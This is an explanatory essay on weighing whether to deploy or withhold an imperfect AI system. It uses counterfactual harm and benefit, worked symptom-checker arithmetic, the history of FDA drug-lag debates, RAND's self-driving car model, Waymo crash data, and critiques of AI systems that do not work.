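# When to deploy an imperfect AI system and when to withhold it

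## The choice between deploying and withholding

Deploying an AI system means using it on real cases, as when a hospital starts using software that reads scans or a city allows driverless taxis on its streets. Every such system makes errors. The regulator, hospital, city or company that controls its release therefore has to decide whether people are better off with the flawed system now or without it until it is improved. The same choice has arisen for decades with drugs and medical devices, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from medicine.

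A decision-maker can err by releasing a system that does more harm than good or by withholding one that would have done more good than harm. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) describe the same two mistakes in drug regulation. An error of commission occurs when a drug kills a patient, and an error of omission occurs when a patient never gets a drug that would have saved them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before anyone may sell it, worries far too much about errors of commission. Costs aside, they say, a patient should want whatever gives the best chance of survival. Doctors treating Zeckhauser's wife for advanced breast cancer disliked bone marrow transplants because the procedure itself killed 4% of patients. When pressed for the gain in survival, the doctors guessed 10%. The couple subtracted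 the 4% from the 10% and chose the transplant.

### Why an error rate does not settle it

Developers usually report how often an AI system is wrong, which is a poor guide to whether to deploy it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that putting a predictive system into an institution changes how the institution treats people, so it should be evaluated as a policy change, by measuring what happens to people under the new policy. Systems with similar aims differ widely in their effects. A data-driven advising scheme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no effect.

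The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, failed to identify 67% of the patients who had it, though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Those figures may well be damning, but they don't measure how many of the sepsis patients the staff would have caught, or caught in time, without the program.

The *comparator* is what would happen to the same people if the AI system were not used. NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for England's health service, normally uses established practice in that service as the comparator, and this can be "no activity" if nothing is currently done. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls for a baseline for any system meant to assist or replace human work, but its *Framing Risk* (2023) acknowledges that one is hard to construct because AI systems carry out tasks differently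 from people.

### A worked example

A symptom checker is a program, now often a chatbot, that asks people about their symptoms and advises them whether to see a doctor. Suppose 1,000 people use one, and 100 of them have a serious illness. Of those 100, 50 would seek care without the checker and 80 do with it. The table splits the 100 by whether they would have sought care without the checker.

| The 100 people who are ill | Seek care with the checker | Stay at home with the checker | Total |
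|---|---|---|---|
| Would have sought care without it | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Would have stayed at home without it | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The checker also sends 60 of the 900 healthy people to a clinic.

The 38 good outcomes are *counterfactual hits* and the 8 bad ones are *counterfactual misses*, meaning that they happen only because people used the system. Both terms come from *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025), and they apply well beyond medicine. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into a Cruise self-driving taxi, which stopped and then pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Lehner and Yeo class this as a counterfactual miss, reasoning that a human driver would not have done it. That is compatible with a Cruise study from about a week earlier, which credited the same taxis with 94% fewer at-fault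 accidents than human ride-hail drivers.

The symptom checker helps 38 ill people and harms 8, for a net gain of 30 more ill people reached. A report of its errors would not include the net gain or the number harmed. It would list 20 missed illnesses and 60 false alarms, an error rate of 8%, without separating the 8 people harmed from the other 12 whose illnesses were missed but who would have stayed at home anyway.

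A checker with the same 20 misses and 60 false alarms could also be harmful. If 90 of the 100 ill people would have sought care on their own, the checker would result in 10 fewer of them seeing a doctor.

The result therefore depends heavily on the figure of 50, and real figures of this kind vary. Cancer Research UK's *50% of UK adults fail to contact their GP within 6 months* reports a poll in which 48% of people who had noticed a "red flag" cancer symptom contacted their family doctor within six months. A larger survey by the same charity in November 2024, reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *One-third of patients do not seek help for ‘red flag’ cancer symptoms*, found that 32% had not done so. Many of the people surveyed will have had symptoms without being ill, so the figures fit the example only loosely. But replacing 50 with 68 reduces the net gain from 30 to 12, even though the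 checker is unchanged.

The false alarms should also be compared with what would have happened without the checker. Some of the 60 healthy people would have gone to a clinic anyway, and the checker may have kept other worried but healthy people at home. Even if all 60 visits are extra, weighing them against the 30 people reached requires a common unit. *Health technology assessment* is the formal weighing of a treatment's or device's benefits, harms and costs to decide whether a health system should use it. Its usual unit is the *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life year, which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent in longer, less healthy life. NICE estimates the years a patient has left after a treatment and weights each by a quality score between 0 and 1, so ten years at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. Suppose that seeing a doctor gains each ill person one QALY. The 60 false alarms would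 then cancel the benefit only if each caused the loss of half a QALY, equivalent to six months of healthy life, which is a lot for a wasted appointment and some worry. This comparison doesn't settle how much the health system should pay for the gain.

A sum of this sort treats the 8 and the 38 as equals, and plenty of people would not. Viscusi and Zeckhauser allow for the disagreement with a weight, *w*, on deaths that the treatment causes. They themselves set *w* at 1. A patient with a *w* of 1.5 would just accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving them and a 10% chance of killing them, since 10 times 1.5 is 15. For the symptom checker the score is 38 − 8*w*, which stays above zero until *w* reaches 4.75. Anyone who thinks that causing a harm is five times as bad as failing to prevent one should refuse the checker. (There is a formal literature on whether to count harm this way at all: *Counterfactual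 harm* (2022) defines harm by comparison with a default action, and Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that such definitions can rank three treatments in a circle.)

In practice, nobody would know that the number was 8. A randomized trial of the checker would show that 50 in 100 ill people seek care without it and 80 in 100 with it, a net gain of 30. It could not show how many people the checker helped and how many it harmed, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the tool. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest limits that such data can support. With no other information about the people in the trial, the number harmed can be as high as the smaller of two figures, the number who would have done well without the tool (here 50) and the number who do badly with it (here 20). In this case, it can also be as low as zero. The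 trial is therefore consistent with 30 people helped and nobody harmed, with 50 helped and 20 harmed, or with anything in between. Details such as age or type of symptom can narrow the range, but rarely to a single number.

### Whose harm gets noticed

Even if a trial cannot identify the people harmed by the symptom checker, newspapers will try to. Each of the 8 people harmed has a serious illness, a late diagnosis and a message on their phone advising them to stay at home. The 38 people helped look like any other patients who sought care in time, and nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. In an illustrative model of AI-assisted cancer screening, Lehner and Yeo suppose that 80% of the missed diagnoses caused by the AI come to light, compared with 1% of the cancers that clinicians found only because of it. At those rates, the symptom checker would have about 6 known victims and an average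 of about 0.4 known beneficiaries, even though it helped nearly five people for every one it harmed.

The visible count may also be too high, because the 12 who would have stayed at home anyway have the same message on their phones, and no one can prove what they would have done without it. Hindsight makes this worse. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on blame for robot errors, notes that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and that they credit good events to many people but blame bad ones on a few. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to show the same bias and to insist, wrongly, that they would never have made the AI's mistake.

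In Lehner and Yeo's cancer-screening model, using AI more than doubles the value of the outcomes, from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But after they subtract the expected penalty for blame, the clinic's own payoff is 0.15, about 16% lower than without the AI. Almost all of that penalty comes from the one case in a hundred where the AI causes a missed cancer. The result is sensitive to the penalty they chose for such a case. If it were 26 points instead of 30, the clinic would do better with the AI. The gap between the patients' interest and the clinic's remains when the numbers change.

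Critics of the FDA have long made this complaint. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, on a website that campaigns against the agency's approach, adds that the mistake of approving a bad drug tends to get corrected because injured patients complain and sue, whereas patients denied a good drug don't know to complain. It quotes Henry Miller, whose FDA team was ready in the early 1980s to recommend approving genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because the speed would look bad if anything went wrong. This is a single anecdote from a critic of the agency. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who share the complaint, also report that the agency roughly halved its review times between 1993 and 2003.

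Blame does not always push people towards caution, either. Some American courts still use a program called COMPAS to forecast whether an offender will commit another crime, despite serious doubts about its accuracy. Lehner and Yeo argue that this is because nobody can reconstruct what a judge would have decided without COMPAS, so nobody can trace a bad parole decision to it. People can also be blamed for disregarding an AI. In an experiment, more than 1,300 participants judged hypothetical malpractice cases and tended to hold radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had caught it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The evidence is mixed on whether people blame a machine more than a human for the same mistake. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment, by Awad and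 colleagues, in which automated drivers got less blame than human drivers when both erred, and another, by Franklin and colleagues, in which automated drivers got more.

### Between full release and refusal

A decision-maker who fears both mistakes has other options, such as restricting who can use the system. A health service could give the symptom checker only to nurses who staff a telephone line, or offer it only where people have no doctor within reach.

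Restricting the system's task can do more. Suppose the checker may tell people to see a doctor but never to stay at home. If people who get no advice do what they would have done anyway, the 8 now seek care, the 38 still do, and the total rises from 80 to 88. However, healthy people lose the reassurance that kept some of them out of the clinic, and people may still take the checker's silence as reassurance. Lehner and Yeo simulated a similar rule for cancer screening, in which clinicians accept the AI's confident positive readings and ignore all its negative ones. The loss from blame fell to roughly zero. Where the AI and clinician disagreed most often, the rule kept about 85% of the benefit of letting the AI decide confident cases, both positive and negative.

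Human review is the most familiar safeguard, and how well it works depends on whether the clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding. A clinician who sees the answer and explanation first can be misled by a persuasive explanation. In Lehner and Yeo's simulation, both patients and the clinic do well when the clinician decides first and consults the AI only when unsure, but the AI then saves no labour because the clinician still has to work through every case. Reviewers can also ignore the AI, as caseworkers largely did in a trial, described by Liu and colleagues, of a tool that recommended programmes for job-seekers. Knowing the AI's error rates can also change how outsiders judge the clinician. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes research in which mock jurors were less inclined to hold a radiologist liable once they had seen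 those rates.

The remaining option is to permit deployment for a limited time, with permission lapsing unless the system's record justifies renewing it. A time limit works best with a rule for stopping early. NIST advises stopping deployment where severe harms are occurring, until people can manage the risk.

None of these measures eliminates the danger. The risk of harm that remains after all planned safeguards are in place is called *residual risk*. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, and declines to say how much an organisation should tolerate. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", and to test against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not mention what would happen to the same people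 without the system.

### Four positions

Some people would deploy a system as soon as those it affects do better with it than under the status quo. Others would withhold it until it meets a fixed standard, even if it already beats the status quo. Others would allow limited use while they gather evidence, then decide whether to expand or end that use. There is also a case for giving access to people who have no alternative, and letting them take risks that a regulator would refuse on behalf of everyone else.

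People who hold these positions often agree about the facts of a given system. They part on the following questions:

- Which comparison should decide: present practice, the best care available, or no care at all?
- Does performance in tests carry over into use?
- Does a better average excuse a fault that the developer already knows about?
- How much benefit is enough?
- Who pays when a deployed system does harm?
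- Can anyone withdraw the system once people have come to rely on it?

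## The case for deploying once a system beats the status quo

People who would deploy a system as soon as it beats the status quo argue that harm from delay is as real as harm from error. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety regulator, said of self-driving cars in 2016, "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." The year before, 35,200 people had died on American roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes the same case and quotes Rosekind. A death that happens because a safer car came late looks like any other road death, so nobody attributes it to the insistence on near-perfection.

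Brad Templeton's *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, written after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, describes a hypothetical prototype that kills one person every million miles, 80 times the rate of human drivers. The prototype would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. But if those miles brought forward by a year a mature car that kills one person every 500 million miles, 2,000 people would die over a trillion miles instead of 12,500. Templeton would not release the prototype, but argues that people who want to slow development must justify their caution, just as developers must justify their risks.

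In this example, however, the 100 deaths come first, and the lives saved later depend on deployment turning the prototype into a good car sooner. Templeton concedes that if the cars never become safer than human drivers, the deaths will have achieved nothing.

### The older argument about drugs

Templeton also says that the FDA's approval process saves thousands of people and leaves millions to die, without naming a study. The classic attempt to measure the cost of drug regulation reached a much more modest figure. In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a new drug worked, where previously they had needed to show only that it was safe. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. (The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.)

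In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law. Fewer than half that many actually appeared. He then weighed what patients had lost by going without good drugs against what they had saved by not buying useless ones. He reasoned that if companies had often fooled doctors before 1962, doctors would have dropped the useless drugs as they learned better, and sales of new drugs would have faded faster before the law than after it. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law's net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on all spending on prescription drugs.

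In the same year, the pharmacologist William Wardell reported that many drugs had reached patients in Britain well before patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman popularised the explanation that officials fear errors of commission more than errors of omission, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser later took up.

Peltzman's critics had several good replies. Introductions of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and were already falling when Congress acted. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell sharply in Britain, where the law did not apply. The American fall was steeper, and they still attributed much of it to regulation, but Peltzman had probably overstated regulation's effect. The FDA objected that a count of new drugs weights near-copies and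 breakthroughs equally.

The most damaging objection is to Peltzman's faith in doctors. After 1962, the FDA reviewed the products it had cleared on safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Many were combinations or variants of older drugs, which Peltzman's count of new chemical compounds left out, so the figures don't refute his estimate directly. But they show that doctors can keep prescribing ineffective products for years, so steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works.

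The drug lag also protected some people. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell was right about the broader class, since related drugs do prevent deaths after heart attacks.

The lag in drug approvals has since disappeared. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA reviewed novel drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts did, while still requiring proof that the drugs worked. Part of the delay that critics had blamed on high standards came from slow paperwork, which a regulator can fix without accepting worse products.

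### RAND's model of self-driving cars

Peltzman had years of drug sales to work with. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, had to estimate the cost of waiting for a product that did not yet exist. Their report *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares three release rules, which admit self-driving cars to the market once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. For each rule, Kalra and Groves calculate road deaths year by year, with the cars and without them. Leaving refinements aside, the lives saved in a year are:

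miles driven by automated cars × (human drivers' deaths per mile − automated cars' deaths per mile)

The user has to supply the numbers. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the inputs:

- how much driving would grow without the cars
- how quickly ordinary cars become safer
- how fast and how widely people adopt automated ones
- how much extra travel the automated cars cause
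- how safe they are at release and later
- whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought

The model doesn't forecast any of these. It calculates the results of each set of assumptions, and Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 sets.

*Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (Canadian Underwriter, 2017) reports that over 15 years, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules under nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, it saved more lives under every combination of conditions Kalra and Groves tried, often by more than half a million.

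RAND compares two hypothetical futures for self-driving cars. In one, Americans can buy cars that are 10% safer than human drivers in 2020. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect, and they arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

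Early release does well in the formula because each year that cars safer than human drivers are on the road adds to the lives saved. Waiting can catch up only if it leads to better cars or much faster adoption. All 500 scenarios share this structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Extra travel could cancel the benefit in the early years. Cars that are 10% safer per mile save no lives if people respond by travelling a little over 11% further in them.

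Kalra and Groves also rely on the claim that deployment speeds improvement. Developers learn from the miles their cars drive, and widely deployed cars drive far more miles than a test fleet. Templeton makes the same point about software, noting that when one car makes a mistake, engineers can correct it in every car. In RAND's example, cars therefore become 90% safer by 2035 if they are released early, but only by 2040 under the strict rule.

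A simplified calculation shows how much depends on those five years. It assumes that human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year throughout, and that adoption and safety rise linearly between RAND's dates. The first two rows of the table follow RAND's futures, and their totals are in almost the same proportion as RAND's. In the third row, deployment does not affect learning, so the cars become 90% safer in 2035 even if nobody is allowed to buy one before then.

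| Release | 80% of miles reached in | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, at 10% safer | 2060 | 840,000 |
| 2040, at 90% safer | 2070 | 430,000 |
| 2035, at 90% safer, with no learning from deployment | 2065 | 580,000 |

Early release still saves more lives without the learning effect, but its advantage shrinks by about a third. Most of the remaining advantage comes from adoption starting earlier. Fewer than 60,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still clearly imperfect. For a 2035 release to match early release, automated cars would have to account for 80% of all miles driven in about 12 years, which seems very fast for something as expensive and long-lasting as a car.

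Early deployment helps only if the public lets it continue. Kalra, a co-author of the model, told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right standard probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, so she did not endorse the 10% rule outright. Cruise's experience supports her worry. California suspended the company's driverless permits after the 2023 accident in San Francisco, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. But Waymo, Google's sister company, kept expanding, so one company's failure need not stop the others.

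It is also hard to know when a car has passed the test. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) and noted that nobody agreed on how to compare the cars with human drivers. Kalra herself had calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover enough miles to demonstrate their safety record on deaths, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. A regulator who applies the 10% rule strictly may therefore have to release the cars before knowing whether they meet it.

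(Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced it.)

Nobody could buy RAND's imagined car in 2020. Instead, companies ran fleets of robotaxis in chosen cities. By July 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. If the company's figures are right, its cars have already cut serious crashes by more than 90% where they operate. Learning to drive that safely may well have required road miles, but it did not require a mass market.

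### The argument from Waymo's record

Advocates of self-driving cars now argue mostly from crash data, and they want faster expansion. John Stossel's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People*, published in Reason in July 2026, says that politicians who slow the cars' arrival "have blood on their hands". Stossel criticises a New York bill that would require a human driver in every vehicle for hire. Its sponsor, Luis Sepulveda, mainly wants to protect more than 100,000 driving jobs, a concern that safety data doesn't address. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises similar reasoning from Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. It likens advocates to people who pull the lever in the trolley problem, killing one person to save five, and then congratulate themselves on minimising the losses.

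Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, has likened Waymo's data to the results of the kind of clinical trial that researchers end early because the treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep anyone on the placebo. He made the comparison in a *New York Times* article of December 2025, excerpted in Bruce Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025). He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that if a disease killed over 100 Americans a day, "we would have declared war".

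Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, adds an example of deaths that go unnoticed. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars froze at junctions and made the news, though none crashed. About 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers on an average day, but those deaths did not make the news. Slotkin blames a double standard, which he says exists partly because nearly all drivers think they are better than average.

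The comparison with a medical trial is limited because nobody assigns journeys at random to Waymo or to a human driver. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups are alike in other respects. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns against comparing a new robotaxi, which has many safety features and drives slowly on good roads, with a population that includes drunk drivers, 20-year-old cars and dangerous weather. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, likewise points out that average crash rates include drunk and distracted driving.

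These objections would be enough to reject a claim that a car was 10% safer, but they matter less for an effect as large as the one Waymo reports. As of July 2026, it reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than its benchmark. Even if a fairer comparison group had such crashes half as often as that benchmark, the reduction would still be 88%.

There is much less evidence on deaths. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025), a reply to Slotkin, notes that human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, and that Waymo's data then covered only 96 million. At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. Slotkin's appeal relies heavily on the 39,000 Americans who die on the roads each year, but his data supported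 weaker conclusions about deaths than about any other outcome.

Drug trials also have safeguards against stopping early because of wishful thinking. An independent committee normally reviews the results as they come in, using a stopping rule that the researchers wrote beforehand. Even so, Bassler and colleagues (2010) found that trials stopped early for benefit reported substantially larger effects than similar trials that ran to completion. Waymo's data had no such committee or rule. American regulators require operators to report crashes, but the mileage and much of the analysis come from the company. Slotkin acknowledges that the figures are Waymo's own and says that peer-reviewed analyses agree, but Waymo employees wrote the one he links to. The insurance claims that Stossel cites are better evidence on this point, because the people who file them have no reason to make Waymo look good.

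Schneier sets Slotkin's analogy beside an opposite one from a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence*. One of its authors argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the testing of self-driving cars has caused, and that a drug company could not excuse the deaths by saying that cancer patients die anyway. But trial monitors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the control group, and hardly any cancer drug trial could finish if they didn't. This analogy therefore needs a fair comparison group as much as Slotkin's does.

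Expanding Waymo's service also differs from giving patients a drug after a trial stops. Those patients get the same drug that researchers tested, while Waymo keeps changing its software and entering new cities. Koopman warns that any such change can make past results a worse guide to future ones. Slotkin's own forecast of a benefit comparable to that of seat belts depends on the results holding up as deployment grows. CleanTechnica agrees with him that the cars need only be measurably better than human drivers, but calls for billions of miles across more climates and kinds of road before anyone declares the trial complete. Most of those miles would have to come from further deployment.

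## The case for withholding until a fixed standard is met

Most AI systems go on sale with far less evidence behind them than Waymo has, and many people who would withhold them doubt that they improve on the status quo. Others would withhold even a system that is an improvement, because they object to the way it causes harm or fear that its release would undermine better services and public trust.

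### The burden of proof

Before 1962, a company that applied to sell a new drug in the United States could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who began reviewing thalidomide for the agency in September 1960, therefore had to keep objecting. Each time she told the manufacturer, Merrell, that its safety data were inadequate, the 60 days started again. She still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects. Merrell had meanwhile given it to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients took it. The FDA later counted 17 affected American children, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

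The 1962 law reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA accepts the evidence for it. When evidence is missing, the maker loses sales, whereas before 1962 patients took the risk. This seems fair, since the maker knows the product best and stands to profit from it.

Compulsory trials have kept many drugs off the market. Roughly four in ten drugs that enter the last stage of testing fail there, after promising results in smaller trials. Pfizer's torcetrapib, for example, raised "good" cholesterol, as its designers intended. But in a trial of 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it (1.2%) died, compared with 59 (0.8%) in the comparison group. No doctor could have noticed that difference by watching patients one at a time.

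The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest organisation of doctors, wants similar evidence for AI. In June 2026, it adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI* (2026) quotes a resolution's call for "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy". However, the AMA has called for the FDA's rules on generative AI, which produces text or images, to vary with a product's risk and support innovation.

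The FDA is still deciding what to require of medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to evaluate them before and after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers replied that technology companies should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

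A rule about who must supply the proof doesn't specify how much proof is enough. It also doesn't cover what people already use. Nobody had to show that web searches and advice from relatives were safe and effective before people used them to decide whether to see a doctor. If only the new system has to pass a test, a worse existing option will sometimes stay in place. This is a serious objection when good evidence would take many years to collect, as with deaths in self-driving cars, but a poor excuse for a company that could run a trial in six months and has chosen not to.

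### Systems that do not work

The common argument that a flawed system is better than nothing holds only if the system does some good, and Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that this cannot be assumed. "Deployed AI systems often do not work", they write, and they fault scholars and policymakers for debating the ethics of systems without first asking whether the systems provide any benefit. They sort the failures into four groups. The table includes some examples more recent than their paper.

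| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The task makes no sense, or nobody can get the data it needs | Software that claims to identify criminals from their faces |
| Engineering failures | The design is flawed, the developers make mistakes in building it, or they leave out safety features | A fraud detector that accuses innocent people |
| Failures after deployment | The system meets unfamiliar conditions, deliberate attacks or unexpected uses | A scan reader that loses accuracy on another hospital's machines |
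| Communication failures | The seller exaggerates or invents what the system can do | A detector of AI-written text, sold as 98% accurate |

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated fraud detector called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of cheating on unemployment benefits. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings, it judged 93% of them wrong. By then it had seized wages and tax refunds from many of the people accused, who would have been far better off if the state had not used MiDAS.

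Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise a narrower class of systems, which predict what a person will do and use the prediction to decide how to treat them. Courts use such systems to decide who should wait for trial in jail, and welfare agencies use them to decide which families to investigate. Wang and colleagues examined eight of them and identified seven recurring problems:

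- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The system may predict the wrong thing, such as arrests when the court cares about crimes.
- The people it judges differ from those in its training data.
- Nobody can predict many social outcomes well, with or without machine learning.
- Adjusting the algorithm cannot fix unequal performance between groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the promised savings.
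- People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for.

They conclude that developers should have to answer these objections before anyone accepts such a system as legitimate.

Later work has supported much of this. The Wisconsin dropout warnings that Liu and colleagues discuss illustrate the first problem, since they appear to have changed little for the students. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) includes a case study of long-term unemployment in Germany, in which expanding the capacity to help people often did more good than improving the predictions. Workado's text detector, listed in the table, is an example of a communication failure. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2025 that its accuracy on general text was 53%, little better than chance.

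But some of the case for withholding is weaker than it once was. People, too, are poor at forecasting each other's behaviour. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgement. Waiting for a better forecast can also lead to worse decisions. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) presents a mathematical model of an agency that collects more observations before choosing whom to help. The agency's predictions about each person improve, but its ranking of who needs help most can get worse.

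Raji and colleagues also wrote before general-purpose chatbots became widespread. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies a taxonomy of functionality failures to general-purpose AI and warns that some problems may appear only in real use. The categories are therefore still useful, but the presumption that systems "often do not work" is weak for the best current models, and many critics of those models now fear their capabilities.

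### Two-tier services

Accepting a second-rate service, even one that is better than nothing, may leave people worse off in the long run if it delays a good one. The doctor and anthropologist Paul Farmer spent much of his career opposing such compromises. In the 1990s, international health officials considered drug-resistant tuberculosis too expensive to treat in poor countries, although patients in rich countries were treated. Farmer's organisation, Partners in Health, treated people in the slums of Lima anyway. Mitnick and colleagues (2003) reported that the treatment had probably cured 83% of those who stayed on it for at least four months. Bulk buying later cut the price of some of the drugs by more than 90%. If everyone had accepted that the poor must make do with cheaper drugs that didn't work for them, nobody would have had much reason to negotiate lower prices.

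The same worry arises with chatbots for mental health. The World Health Organization's 2020 survey found fewer than two mental-health workers per 100,000 people in low-income countries, compared with more than 60 in high-income ones. Chatbots seem an obvious way to fill the gap. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, describes how people who accept a machine companion as better than nothing come to see it as better than something, and eventually better than anything. If health ministries reason the same way, they may stop training therapists.

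In England, NICE recommended Beating the Blues, a computer program that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, for people with mild or moderate depression in 2006. In a randomized trial of 691 patients, Gilbody and colleagues (2015) found that adding this program or a free alternative to a family doctor's usual care brought no significant benefit. Most patients hardly used the programs. A health service that counted those patients as treated would have overestimated how much therapy it was providing.

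Yet withholding a cheap service does not guarantee a better one. Suppose a chatbot provides 30% of the benefit of a human therapist, and therapists would reach a district in ten years if nobody introduced the chatbot. If the chatbot delays them by *d* years, people gain the equivalent of 0.3 × (10 + *d*) years of human therapy and lose *d* years of it. The loss exceeds the gain only if the delay is longer than about 4.3 years. If therapists were 30 years away, the delay would have to exceed about 13 years.

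The two-tier argument is therefore strongest where the better service is nearly available. Even then, withholding the system means that people who are ill now go without for the sake of people who will be ill later. There is little evidence on how long such delays last, so anyone who relies on the argument should at least be able to say who would supply the better service if the system were withheld, and when.

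Low-cost care can also be effective. In Zimbabwe, the Friendship Bench programme trains lay health workers, many of them grandmothers, to offer talking therapy on benches outside clinics. In a randomized trial by Chibanda and colleagues (2016), 14% of those who received the therapy had symptoms of depression after six months, compared with 50% of the control group. The programme does not replace psychiatrists, but the trial results justify its use.

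### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think that it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. In Philippa Foot's 1967 essay on abortion, a doctor has a single large dose of a scarce drug, which could save one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. The doctor may give it to the five and let the one die. But the doctor may not kill a person to make a serum from the body, even if the serum would save five. Foot explains the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to aid them.

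The distinction supports caution for a company that sells the symptom checker described earlier. It is a reason to give more weight to the 8 people the checker harms than to the 38 it helps.

For the regulator, however, the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, taken literally, counts against the ban. By forbidding the checker, the regulator prevents a willing company from helping 38 people, and a bystander who holds back a lifeguard has done more than let the swimmer drown. Jessica Flanigan makes this kind of argument in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) against drug regulators, whom she regards as responsible for the deaths of patients they keep from getting a drug. If the regulator permits the checker, the company harms the 8 and the regulator merely allows it.

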